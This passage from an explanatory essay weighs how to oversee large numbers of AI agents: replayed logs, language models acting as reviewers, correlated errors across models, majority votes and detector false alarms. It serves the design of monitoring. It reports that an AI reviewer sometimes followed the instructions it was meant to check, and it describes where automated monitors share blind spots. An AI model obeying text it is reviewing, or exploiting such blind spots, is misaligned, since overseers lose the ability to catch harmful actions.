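Replaying a log is different from running the agent again. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that language models can give different outputs even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, so a second run may not repeat the mistake. Foster adds that a failure can result from a series of decisions that each looked reasonable, so someone looking for one faulty step may not find one.

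### Automated review instead of a better display

Some people would reject the comparison because it assumes that a person must monitor the agents. A person couldn't read everything that 1,000 agents write with any display, but other language models could. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes the hope that models can take over evaluation and supervision as these tasks become harder for people.

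The same paper finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same pattern in more accurate models. A more capable reviewer model may therefore share more of the agents' blind spots.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. Using models from several companies isn't enough either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers can overstate how different the models are. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026)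 points out that even very different models can fail together if they all receive the same faulty evidence.

This weakens the earlier case for a second detector. Adding one would cut false alarms to 20 an hour only if the two detectors made independent mistakes. If their false alarms overlapped as much as the failures in Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment, the pair would produce about 1,900 an hour.

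AI reviewers can also miss most of what people notice. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on the files that tell coding agents how to behave. The AI reviewers found only 1.3% to 3.9% of the valid concerns that human reviewers had raised, and in several cases one followed the instructions it was supposed to check. But judging instructions is unusually hard because there is no correct answer to compare them with. Comparing a refund with the original order is easier, and a program may do it very well.

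People share blind spots too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that people had written independently failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. The reason to keep a human supervisor is therefore that people and models may miss different things. A company can test this by giving both the same seeded events.

Even with automated review, a person who has to act on the results still needs a display. The reviewer then becomes another detector, with its own threshold and false alarms. A company could let the reviewer stop agents without asking anyone, but it would still need another way to find harmful actions the reviewer allowed.
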